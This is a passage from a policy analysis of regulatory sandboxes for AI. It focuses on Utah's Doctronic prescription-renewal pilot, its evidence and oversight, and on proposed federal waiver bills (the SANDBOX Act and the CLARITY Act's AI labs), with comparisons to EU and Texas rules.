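Allen also thinks sandboxes make regulators less independent. An agency that has chosen a firm and spent months helping it may become its "cheerleader". If the technology is complicated, the agency may depend on the firm to explain the risks. Because firms volunteer for sandboxes, regulators learn nothing from companies that designed their products to comply from the start, or from those that insist the law does not apply to them.

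She worries more broadly that governments will compete to be lenient. A sandbox signals that a country welcomes business, and countries that want the same companies have a reason to offer easier terms than their rivals. Companies may then conclude that they do not need to design products that comply with the law.

The FCA rejects this description. According to Euromoney's *FX*, the regulator says that it has no intention of presiding over a "free-for-all" and that new products do not require one. In 2019 the FCA wrote that it did not aim to offer the "most attractive" sandbox. In its 2015 paper, however, it argued that Britain had to remain "an attractive market" to stay Europe's leading center for financial technology.

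The FCA's actions support its reply better than its statements do. It has turned away most applicants, kept its licensing conditions and rarely waived a rule, which a regulator trying to attract business by being lax would not do. Allen's criticism applies more strongly to programs that suspend legal protections.

Her strongest example is from Canada, where provincial securities regulators admitted cryptocurrency trading platforms to a sandbox. Douglas Sarro, a Canadian law professor, found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar one or after it had hurt enough customers to attract public attention. The platforms still could not comply with securities law when their time in the sandbox ran out. The regulators kept the special terms in place rather than close businesses that by then had many customers.

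Critics of early relief predict this kind of entrenchment. It is less likely under the British design, because a firm's authorization stays restricted until the firm qualifies for a full one. The Canadian platforms were able to grow before they had shown they could meet the ordinary rules.

Allen adds that the case for loosening rules is weaker in fields that already attract plenty of investment, such as finance and AI. At least one bill in Congress would let American financial firms test AI in a sandbox. By the same reasoning, legal services are a better candidate, because ownership rules had kept most outside investors out of law firms.

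## Utah's AI sandbox

In 2024, while Utah's legal-services program was still running, the state legislature created a separate sandbox for artificial intelligence. The law, S.B. 149, set up the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax state rules for one company's product at a time. The office's most disputed agreement lets Doctronic, a private company, use AI to renew prescriptions, which state law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals.

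### What the law allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant relief only if the head of the agency that regulates the industry also signs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For health care, that agency is usually the Utah Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months. The office can extend it, or end it at any time for any reason. Only the legislature, or the agency through ordinary rulemaking, can change the rule for everyone else.

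The main purpose of an agreement is to collect evidence on whether the rule should change. The office reports its findings to the legislature every November and can recommend new laws. The FAA, by contrast, collected monthly reports from drone operators but had no routine way to analyze them.

JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes two smaller, earlier agreements, one with ElizaChat for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and one with Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose certain dental conditions.

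### Doctronic's evidence

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. It signed its contract with the state in October 2025, and the office has published the text as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that holds records of dispensed drugs. It can then approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of eligible drugs had about 190 common medicines, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants and birth control.

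As evidence, Doctronic offered a study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%, or all but four. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the software's in 36.1% of cases. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

The study tested the software on urgent-care cases, but the contract was for renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions. An urgent-care patient arrives with a new complaint, whereas someone renewing a blood pressure prescription has usually had the condition for years, and the decision depends on whether anything has changed since a doctor last checked. Judging that may require a kidney test result that the patient does not mention and that is not in the dispensing record. The office later conceded in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that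 urgent care and chronic renewals are "not interchangeable". The 500 cases justified trying the software under close supervision, as the state did at first, but they provided little evidence about whether it could renew prescriptions alone.

### The rules relaxed

The licensing division agreed not to treat Doctronic's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also relaxed parts of Utah's telehealth law, including a duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient.

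In another concession to doctors, the contract says that the division will not enforce its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This clause is hard to reconcile with the office's general statement that professional licensing standards remain "untouched." Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, which the office presents as a guarantee that someone is accountable. An injured patient could still sue the doctor, but the threat of losing a license would be much weaker.

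The contract reduces human review in steps.

| Phase | Cases covered by the original contract | When a doctor reviews the AI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Before the renewal goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Afterward, in every case |
| 3 | All later patients | Afterward, in a monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

These steps depend on how much people use the service, which avoids the main flaw of the spaceflight moratorium, its fixed end date. But while the contract named several things to measure, such as how often doctors agreed with the AI, it did not set the results required before review could be reduced.

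The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since been stricter. Under its agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, the AI's decisions must match doctors' in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the office's fact sheet.

The office has also changed the trigger for Doctronic's move to phase 2. Each group of medications now moves separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group, and only if the office approves. This is an improvement because, under the old trigger, 250 patients renewing mostly allergy pills could have ended advance review for blood thinners.

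Doctronic must report every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and what complaints it received. It must also report any harm it becomes aware of that resulted from a renewal.

### Who pays for a mistake

The contract leaves patients' right to sue intact, but Doctronic asserted in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A court might have refused to enforce these terms, but an injured patient who read them could easily have given up on suing.

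In May 2026, four months after the public launch, the office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice waiver and stop applying its contract's liability cap, which the state had never granted, to renewals. The office now bars companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and asks applicants to submit their customer agreements before it signs anything.

The office also requires companies either to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves, though self-insurance offers little protection when a start-up has few assets. The main terms of Doctronic's 2025 contract were vaguer and required only that the company have adequate "financial resources".

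### The medical board's call for a halt

The state announced the program on January 6, 2026, although KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that it had gone live in December. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that members of the state's medical licensing board, which advises the licensing division, learned of the program only afterward, from the news. The article adds that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program is a doctor.

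Eleven of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members signed a letter on April 20 asking the state to suspend the program immediately. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). A doctor may need to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or catch a dangerous combination of drugs, and a patient who keeps refilling without that check could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

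The state refused the next day. Its main reason, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that the program was still in phase 1, so a doctor approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. Several medical professionals had also reviewed the plan before launch, and the state could cancel the agreement if the results were bad. The state also complained that the board should have deliberated in a public meeting before sending such a letter.

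The state's response was persuasive about the risk to patients that April, but it did not answer the board's deeper objection to refills without a doctor's reassessment. Phase 3 would allow such refills.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the call for suspension. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe, but did not ask the state to stop the supervised phase.

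The program continued, but the office changed it in response to the criticism. After board members questioned several drugs on the list, the office consulted clinical experts and removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, which treats headaches. It also proposed that patients taking certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists had reviewed the drug list before launch, so a second group of doctors evidently found problems that the first had missed or accepted. This is a good reason to consult the board earlier. The board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the office.

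Critics also wanted Doctronic to see each patient's full medical record, which contains test results and doctors' notes that Surescripts lacks. The office considered requiring this, but decided instead that Doctronic should recommend that patients either share the record or have a free video visit, and should note the reason if a patient declines both.

The office bases its argument on how refills already work. Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and busy clinics often approve refills without much review. A strict rule would also exclude many people without a regular doctor, a group that makes up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. But a pharmacist's emergency refill lasts 30 days or the length of the last fill, and the pharmacist may know the patient. The office accepts in its memo that missing information does the most harm in chronic care, where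 Doctronic operates.

### The federal position

Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signaled it does not plan to intervene. Public Citizen cites legal scholars who think such software is probably a medical device and needs federal review.

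The FDA's restraint therefore matters about as much as Utah's waiver, because without that restraint Doctronic could comply with every term of the state contract and still face federal enforcement. An agency commits itself to very little by signaling that it does not plan to act.

### What the agreement rates measure

The office released early results in May 2026, in a datasheet covering about five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both report the figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

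Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal in about 72. The first doctor accepted 65 or 66 of these recommendations, the second accepted about four more, and neither accepted the remaining two. The AI sent the other 28 requests to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in about nine.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither article gives the number of cases. If there had been 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval around the 91% figure would run from about 86% to 94%. The reviewers were doctors working for Doctronic, and the office has since started an independent review.

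The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so the approval rate could only rise. A fairer test would also send the second doctor a random sample of renewals that the first had approved, since the second doctor might object to some of those too. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the 98% standard in the Legion agreement, though the two programs may define agreement slightly differently.

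A doctor's agreement with the AI also does not show that a renewal was safe, because the doctor judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI did not ask about a recent fall, or the patient forgot to mention a new medicine, the AI and the doctor could both approve a harmful renewal, which would be listed in the datasheet as a success. Doctors may also defer to the software, especially when they have many cases to review. The American College of Physicians and Public Citizen both warn about this tendency, known as automation bias.

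Disagreement between the AI and doctors is just as hard to interpret. A doctor who insists on a blood test before renewing a prescription may prevent an injury, or may leave a patient without medicine for two weeks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement and, in the first months, rated none above "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are more useful than a percentage alone, but they are the tested company's own judgments about what might have happened to patients.

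The office compares these disagreements with disagreements between doctors. Its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI "as often as they agree with each other", but give no figures. The comparison is useful because if two doctors disagree about 9% of renewals, nobody should expect the AI to agree with either of them 99% of the time. A 91% agreement rate would then not suggest that the AI was wrong in one case out of eleven.

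An AI can disagree with doctors as often as they disagree with each other and still be more dangerous. Suppose two doctors review the same 1,000 prescription renewals and differ on 90, never dangerously and nearly always over whether to ask for a routine blood test. The AI also differs from each doctor on 90, but in five of those it has missed a combination of drugs that could put someone in the hospital.

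If the office measures how often doctors disagree using cases in which the first doctor already had doubts, it will overstate their disagreement on ordinary renewals and make the AI look better by comparison. Two doctors should review the same randomly chosen cases without seeing each other's answers or the AI's. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish their AI's disagreement rate beside "a measured baseline" for human reviewers.

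### What 250 cases can show about harm

If 250 renewals harm nobody, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of harm at 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would harm 1,200 people.

As in the British tests of automated financial advice, a clean record in phase 1 reflects the work of the software and its human reviewer together, so this limit doesn't apply to the AI alone. The record of the AI acting alone begins in phase 2. If the next 1,000 renewals also harm nobody, the upper limit for the AI alone will be 0.3%.

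The new trigger raises the total number of cases without lengthening the record for any one drug group. The contract sorts its drugs into about nine classes. If the office uses those classes as groups, phase 1 will cover at least 2,250 prescriptions by the time the last group finishes, lowering the limit for the whole program to about 0.13%. The limit for blood thinners alone would still be 1.2%, which is the relevant figure for a patient taking one. The evidence is weaker still because several renewals for one person are not independent trials, and Fierce Healthcare reports that many patients quickly return for a second or third prescription.

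Showing that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 causes serious harm would take 30,000 renewals with no serious harm. Doctronic could reach that number if the service grows, but the renewals would be good evidence only if somebody checked for harm. After three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. But a patient who bleeds internally will go to an emergency room and may never tell Doctronic. Contacting every patient a month after the renewal, or checking hospital records with patients' consent, would make a count of zero much more convincing.

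Changes to the software can also make the earlier cases less relevant. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. That might help patients get their medicine, but it would also raise the risk of harm, and the first 250 cases would reflect the more cautious version. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, worries about this kind of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes after approval with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

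There is even less evidence of benefit. The office's three-month update mentions encouraging anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages, but says that most measurements of benefit will come in later phases. The potential benefit is large because not taking prescribed medicine causes avoidable illness and death. The test is whether Doctronic's patients miss fewer doses than similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way, which agreement between doctors and the software does not measure.

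### The October expansion

Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase 1. The partnership's first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and any extension required the office to make a new decision.

Utah approved more medical AI before Doctronic reached the later phases. On October 5, 2026, the state announced three new pilots, which cover initial acne prescriptions, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually operate without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

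The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI makes a diagnosis and starts a treatment, so the office set tighter limits. The AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. At first, two doctors independently approve each prescription. They can start reviewing prescriptions after the fact only once they have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the AI has not missed any case that its safety rules should have stopped. A mistake with an acne cream is also usually easier to reverse than one with a heart drug.

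The expansion also brings in outside evaluators, Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The office has contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Under the office's current rules, independent firms and academic health organizations check companies' decision logs and try to break their safeguards. New applicants must also pass a clinical and technical review by an approved third party before they start.

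These changes address the weakest part of the Doctronic evidence, which is that the company's own doctors graded its software. They will also add work for a young office that told the medical board it had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. If the evaluators report only agreement rates, Utah will have a more reliable measure of how often doctors and AI make the same decision, but it still won't know how often patients are harmed.

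## Proposals to waive existing rules for AI

Utah could waive only its own rules for Doctronic, not federal ones. Two proposals in Congress would let the federal government waive its rules for AI products. The *SANDBOX Act*, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025, would apply to nearly every federal agency. A section of the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill, would apply to banks and other financial firms. Neither is law, and both will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

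### How a company would get a federal waiver

The SANDBOX Act would allow waivers of federal regulations, guidance documents and agencies' published answers to frequently asked questions. The waivers could apply to regulations that a statute orders an agency to write, but not to the statute itself. The federal standards for car mirrors, the FDA's rules for medical devices and the NRC's rules on control-room staffing would all be eligible if the applicant's product used AI "in whole or in part".

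An application would go through these steps.

1. The company applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It names each rule it wants waived and explains why the benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks.
2. OSTP sends the application within 14 days to every agency whose rules are involved.
3. Each agency has 90 days to approve or refuse, and can ask for one 30-day extension.
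4. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to OSTP's director, who has 60 days to uphold or reverse the refusal.
5. After approval, the company signs an agreement with OSTP and the agency that lists the waived rules and the precautions it must take.

If an agency misses its 90-day deadline, the director presumes that it does not object and may go ahead. That is a short time for a hard technical question. The NRC had been reviewing NuScale's reactor for more than three years before the agency's advisers raised the problem of diluted cooling water.

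Not responding is also the easiest choice for an overworked agency, because either decision requires paperwork. To refuse a waiver, the agency must explain how it could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and why the agency cannot approve part of the request. To approve one, it must list the risks and describe how the company will reduce them. If the request is approved because the agency did not respond, there is no written decision. The company's agreement must address the risks in that decision, and its warnings to consumers must describe the same risks, so both would lack the information they depend on.

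The director could also reverse an agency's refusal. OSTP is a small policy office that does not license or inspect anything, but it could overrule the FDA on a medical device if the director decided that the company's appeal had "sufficiently" addressed the agency's concerns. The agency's head would still have to be a party to the agreement, and the bill does not specify what happens if he or she refuses to sign.

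The director could also apply for a waiver of any rule if the waiver would advance the use of AI. If the agency refused, the director would answer its objections in writing and then decide whether to grant the waiver. Companies could then apply to use it. The Center for American Progress objects that the bill amounts to broad deregulation. This provision is good evidence for that view, because it lets one official request a waiver and approve it over the objections of the agency that knows the subject.

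### Which risks the agency would weigh

An applicant has to show at least one benefit from a list that includes helping consumers, creating jobs and improving "the operational efficiency of the business of the applicant". A company that saved money by skipping a safety test could therefore count the saving as a benefit.

The definitions of risk are narrower. A "health and safety risk" is one that is "likely to cause" death, bodily harm or a substantial effect on someone's health. Suppose a product has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing each user. Among a million users, it would kill about 100. An agency could reasonably treat those deaths as likely, but a company could argue that the definition applies to each user separately, and that no particular user is likely to die. A one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill thousands is harder to fit under either reading, since the disaster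 probably won't happen.

"Risk of economic damage" means a likelihood of "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". This covers a robot that breaks a window, but probably not software that loses someone's savings through bad investment advice, unless the advice also counts as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. Bad advice given honestly may not count as one.

### Renewal, scale and reported harm

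A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The director must grant each renewal unless the company has broken its agreement and cannot correct the problem, or relevant circumstances have materially changed, in which case the company has to apply again. The company doesn't have to show that its product has been safe to renew the waiver. A director could treat a series of injuries as a material change, but the bill does not require the director to do so.

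The bill also sets no limit on how many people could use the product. It describes tests "on a limited basis" without giving a number. A carmaker whose vehicles use AI could apparently seek a waiver to get around NHTSA's yearly limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles. A cap matters most when the harm rate is unknown. If a product seriously injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 20,000 users would injure about two people, while a national launch with 20 million users would injure about 2,000.

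Companies must report an incident within 72 hours if it harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage, or involves an unfair or deceptive practice. The deadline is strict because it runs from the incident, not from when the company discovers it. But the health and safety requirement covers only consumers, a term the bill doesn't define. A company might argue that it did not have to report a death like that of the woman killed by Uber's test car in Tempe, since she was crossing the road and not using Uber's service.

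The director can revoke a waiver only if the company breaks its agreement and fails to correct the violation within 30 days, a period the director can extend. Reported harm does not suspend a waiver, and the bill provides no way to stop a test that is hurting people if the company has followed its agreement. An agency could solve this by writing a duty to pause after a serious injury into the agreement, though it would have less influence over the terms after a silent approval. By comparison, Utah's office can end an agreement at any time for any reason, and California took Waymo's cars off its freeways within six days of an incident.

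The bill's reporting requirements are better. Each company must tell OSTP how many consumers used its product, describe every adverse incident and identify unanticipated risks. It must report three times, first 40 days after the waiver begins, again soon after the halfway point, and finally 30 days before the end. OSTP must report to Congress each year on the harms and the number of people affected. With counts of incidents and users, an outsider could calculate a rough harm rate, which is still impossible for most driverless-car companies. However, each company would do its own counting and would not have to compare its results with existing practice.

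A waiver under the SANDBOX Act could not remove consumers' existing rights to seek actual damages or an equitable remedy, such as a court order to stop doing something. A company with a waiver would also have to tell consumers that it is not immune from civil liability. Doctronic's customers, by contrast, had to read terms asserting that they couldn't hold the company liable for malpractice. The bill's protection of the right to sue does not mention punitive damages, or the fixed sums that some laws award to people who cannot prove a financial loss. As with other exemptions, a waiver could also weaken an injured person's case. Even so, the bill would leave much more of a developer's liability in place than bills that would limit lawsuits directly.

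### A yearly list of rules to repeal

Each May, the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. The FAA did something similar when it turned night-flying waivers for drones into a general rule. The list would also give Congress a regular account of which rules companies find hardest to follow, which it now lacks.

Besides rules that companies had safely done without, the list must include any rule the director wants to repeal "for any reason". The bill also requires an explanation of why each rule that an agency refused to waive should be changed, though this may be a drafting mistake.

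Congress would consider the list under special procedures. A House committee would have ten legislative days to act before losing control of the resolution, and the full House would debate it for two hours. In the Senate, a simple majority could bring it to the floor. The bill doesn't limit Senate debate once it is there, so opponents could apparently still require supporters to get 60 votes to end debate.

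Repeal would also affect companies that had never been in the program. A driverless van with rear-facing sensors may be safe without mirrors, but a van with a human driver still needs them. Repealing the mirror rule for both would go beyond what the test had shown to be safe. Congress could instead amend the rule to exempt only driverless vehicles with such sensors.

### The case for a federal program

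The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* lists the US Chamber of Commerce, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Abundance Institute among the bill's supporters. In that announcement, Cruz argues that outdated federal rules hold developers back and that if China wins the AI race, the world order could be built on "surveillance and coercion". The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan also called for sandboxes.

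Competition with China is a reason to remove pointless delays, but it does not show which rules are pointless. Supporters' better argument is that agencies are blamed for approving harmful products but rarely for delaying useful ones. If the FDA spends three years without deciding on a product, the patients who might have benefited rarely find out. General Motors waited more than two years for a decision on its vehicle without a steering wheel, then gave up. A deadline forces the agency to decide, and an appeal to a different office gives the applicant a second hearing from people who don't have to defend the original decision.

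The program would also be narrower than a moratorium. Each company would have to name the rules that block its product, and all its other legal duties would remain. Each waiver would have an end date, the government would receive reports, and the whole program would expire after 12 years. If agencies used the application process well, they could learn which rules serve no purpose when software does the work, and keep the others.

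The White House science adviser's favorite precedent is the drone waivers, but under the 2012 drone law the FAA had to find that an aircraft could fly safely before it granted one. Under the SANDBOX Act, an agency would instead decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and a waiver could be granted even if the agency didn't respond. Supporters could add a limit on users and a power to suspend harmful tests without giving up much of what they want, since neither would delay an application.

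### AI test projects at banks

The U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (CLARITY Act) is mainly about which federal agency regulates which cryptocurrencies, but a section of the July 2026 version would have six banking, consumer-finance and housing regulators each set up an "AI Innovation Lab". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025) proposed labs with the same name.

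A lab is an office that takes applications to test AI products. In its application, a bank would name a regulation it wants the agency to waive or modify, and propose an "alternative compliance strategy", meaning another way to comply. It would also propose an end date and limits on the project's size. If the agency agreed, it could enforce the regulation only as the strategy sets out.

The labs could avoid the problem that led Upstart to give up its no-action letter, because they would have to write procedures for changing a project after approval. A lender could then update its model without starting again. JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that supporters argue the labs would give firms flexibility while regulators evaluate the risks.

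The approval standard is the weakest part of the plan. An agency must approve a project if the applicant shows it is "more likely than not" to meet the requirements, one of which is that it would not endanger the financial system. Read literally, this would require a regulator to approve a project even if they saw a 40% chance that it would endanger the financial system. That standard is too low when the risk is a banking crisis, though it is sensible for deciding who pays for minor damage to a car.

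The agency has 120 days to decide and can extend that by another 120. If it still has not decided, the application "will automatically be deemed approved and effective", presumably on the terms the bank proposed.

The same bill contains a more cautious program, the "Micro-Innovation Sandbox", in which the country's securities and commodities regulators would let small firms test new financial products, including ones that use AI.

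| | SANDBOX Act | AI Innovation Labs | Micro-Innovation Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies with a US business whose product uses AI | Financial firms under six federal regulators | Firms with at most 25 employees and $10 million in yearly revenue |
| Longest term | 10 years | No maximum | 3 years |
| Limits on scale | None | The firm proposes limits, and the agency may set others | Customer limits for each activity, and at most $20 million in customers' and investors' money |
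| If the agency doesn't answer | OSTP may proceed after 90 days, or 120 with an extension | Automatic approval after 240 days | The firm may apparently start after 180 business days |
| Published results | Yearly report to Congress, with companies' names and the number of consumers | Yearly combined findings, without companies' names | Each firm's application and progress reports, minus confidential parts |

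The labs would also produce the least useful evidence. The July text does not require banks to report how many customers took part or how many complained, and the agencies could not name the banks in their yearly reports. If one lender's model harmed many customers and nine other lenders' models did well, the public would see only the combined findings.

### Objections to the labs

On July 31, 2026, a coalition of 78 civil rights, labor and consumer groups asked Senate leaders to remove the section. In a letter published by Americans for Financial Reform, they argue that the section would let almost any company using AI request a full waiver of civil rights and consumer protections. JURIST notes that the groups do not oppose AI in finance and accept that it can cut costs and detect fraud.

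*Sandbox or Quicksand* (Woodall 2026), written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, makes the most detailed case against the bill. Its best argument is that the bill could encourage banks to add AI to a product to escape a rule, because only projects that make "substantial use" of AI qualify and the bill does not define "substantial". A practice that is illegal for a loan officer could become legal when software does it. Drone law once had a similar flaw, since hobbyists and companies flying the same machine faced different rules for reasons unrelated to risk.

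Woodall also objects that an agency would have to go to court to stop a dangerous project. The July text would let it sue if a project presents "an immediate danger to consumers or investors" or certain other risks, including risks to financial markets. He doubts that a lawsuit could move fast enough, and points out that a regulator might not learn of the danger if the bank's approved strategy excluded ordinary supervision. The House version would let agencies order a project to stop without going to court, but only once it was causing "unmitigable or irreparable harm".

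Woodall goes too far in saying that the legislation does not give regulators authority to impose needed limits. The July text lets an agency set any additional conditions it chooses, and agencies could still act against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe banking practices. But the text does not require agencies to use these powers, so the protection would depend on who ran the agency.

He and the coalition also say the waivers would cover federal laws, but the July text lets a bank ask to waive only regulations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still prohibit discrimination in lending. But agencies enforce such laws largely through detailed regulations, which banks could ask to waive. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, warns that banks could test lending software without sending "adverse action" notices, which tell rejected applicants why a lender turned them down. Someone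 who never gets a reason may not suspect discrimination, so keeping the right to sue would be of little use.

### The failed vote in September

The House passed the CLARITY Act in July 2025 by 294 to 134. On September 15, 2026, a Senate vote to take up the bill failed 49 to 50, 11 votes short of the 60 needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted no, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

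The AI labs were still in the bill that morning, when the ACLU urged senators to block them, but they do not seem to have decided the vote. *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (Crypto in America, 2026) describes disputes over President Trump's crypto business interests, over rewards on digital dollars that banks feared would draw away deposits, and over software developers' criminal liability, but does not mention the AI section. The defeat is therefore weak evidence of whether senators would support the labs on their own.

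EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that the CLARITY Act was still waiting for another vote in late October. Democrats then won control of both chambers in the November elections. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass before January 3 and a new Democratic version more probable. House Democrats are already discussing a version that would build on a crypto investors' bill of rights. If the current bill fails, the labs would need new sponsors or a place in another bill.

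### Europe's sandboxes

The European Union's AI Act spares good-faith participants in its sandboxes from administrative fines but not from liability. A firm must still work toward full compliance, and the regulator helps it understand what that requires. The American bills would instead exempt the firm from the rule during the test.

Under Article 57 of the Act, European national authorities may also suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, if the test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that nobody can adequately reduce. They do not have to show that the firm broke its agreement, as OSTP would have to, or ask a court, as an American bank regulator might have to.

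This design has barely been tested, because most member states have not built a sandbox. The Act originally required each country to have at least one running, alone or jointly, by August 2, 2026. Only Spain's was operating as of August 2025, according to a count cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 systems in the Act's high-risk category, which includes software for hiring and lending.

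In June 2026 EU governments gave final approval to a one-year delay. The new deadline is August 2, 2027, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The same law lets the European Commission's AI Office open an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. An EU-wide sandbox might help firms that sell in many countries, since the difficulty of operating across jurisdictions kept Arizona's financial sandbox small.

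Countries may have held back from setting up sandboxes partly because they didn't know what was required. Shaping Tomorrow reports that the Commission had not adopted the detailed rules for sandboxes, so each government had to design its own. Sandboxes are also expensive to run well. Marcelin cites a World Bank warning, based on financial sandboxes, that extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. An agency that helps each firm comply has to hire people who understand the firm's product. The American bills reduce some of this work by approving applications even if nobody finishes reviewing them.

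### Texas

Texas created its AI sandbox in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a state license or other authorization it would normally need, and the state can extend the test for good cause. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish the company for violating a rule the state has waived.

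The state cannot waive the same law's bans on certain uses of AI, including systems intentionally developed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Participants must report every quarter on their system's performance, their steps to reduce risks and the feedback they have received from consumers. State agencies can recommend removing a participant if its system poses "an undue risk to public safety or welfare", even if the company has kept every promise in its application. The SANDBOX Act would be much safer with a similar provision and the power to act on it.

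Like Utah, Texas can waive only its own rules. The SANDBOX Act would have OSTP accept joint applications for relief from state and federal rules, which could make programs like these much more attractive.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would add a requirement instead of waiving one. A developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced AI model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the approval process. As of early December, the bill had not become law, and it too will expire with this Congress.

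Such a regulator would have the same shortage of evidence as an agency considering a waiver, because an unreleased model has no operating record. It would have to rely on tests, as the NRC did with NuScale's scale model, and decide how much uncertainty to accept. The main difference is that an approval requirement keeps the model unreleased until the regulator is satisfied, while the SANDBOX Act can let a product reach the public if the regulator takes too long.

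Congress could in principle pass both bills, since the MONITOR Act concerns the release of powerful models and the SANDBOX Act concerns rules for products. But the SANDBOX Act covers regulations that Congress has ordered an agency to write, so OSTP could waive the MONITOR Act's regulations unless lawmakers excluded them. If it did, only the requirements in the statute itself would still apply.

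## Proposals to shield AI developers from lawsuits

The SANDBOX Act would let a company skip a federal rule but would still let injured people sue for their actual losses. Other bills would limit the lawsuits themselves. None of the broad shields has become law, and most new liability proposals in Congress in the autumn of 2026 would instead make AI developers easier to sue.

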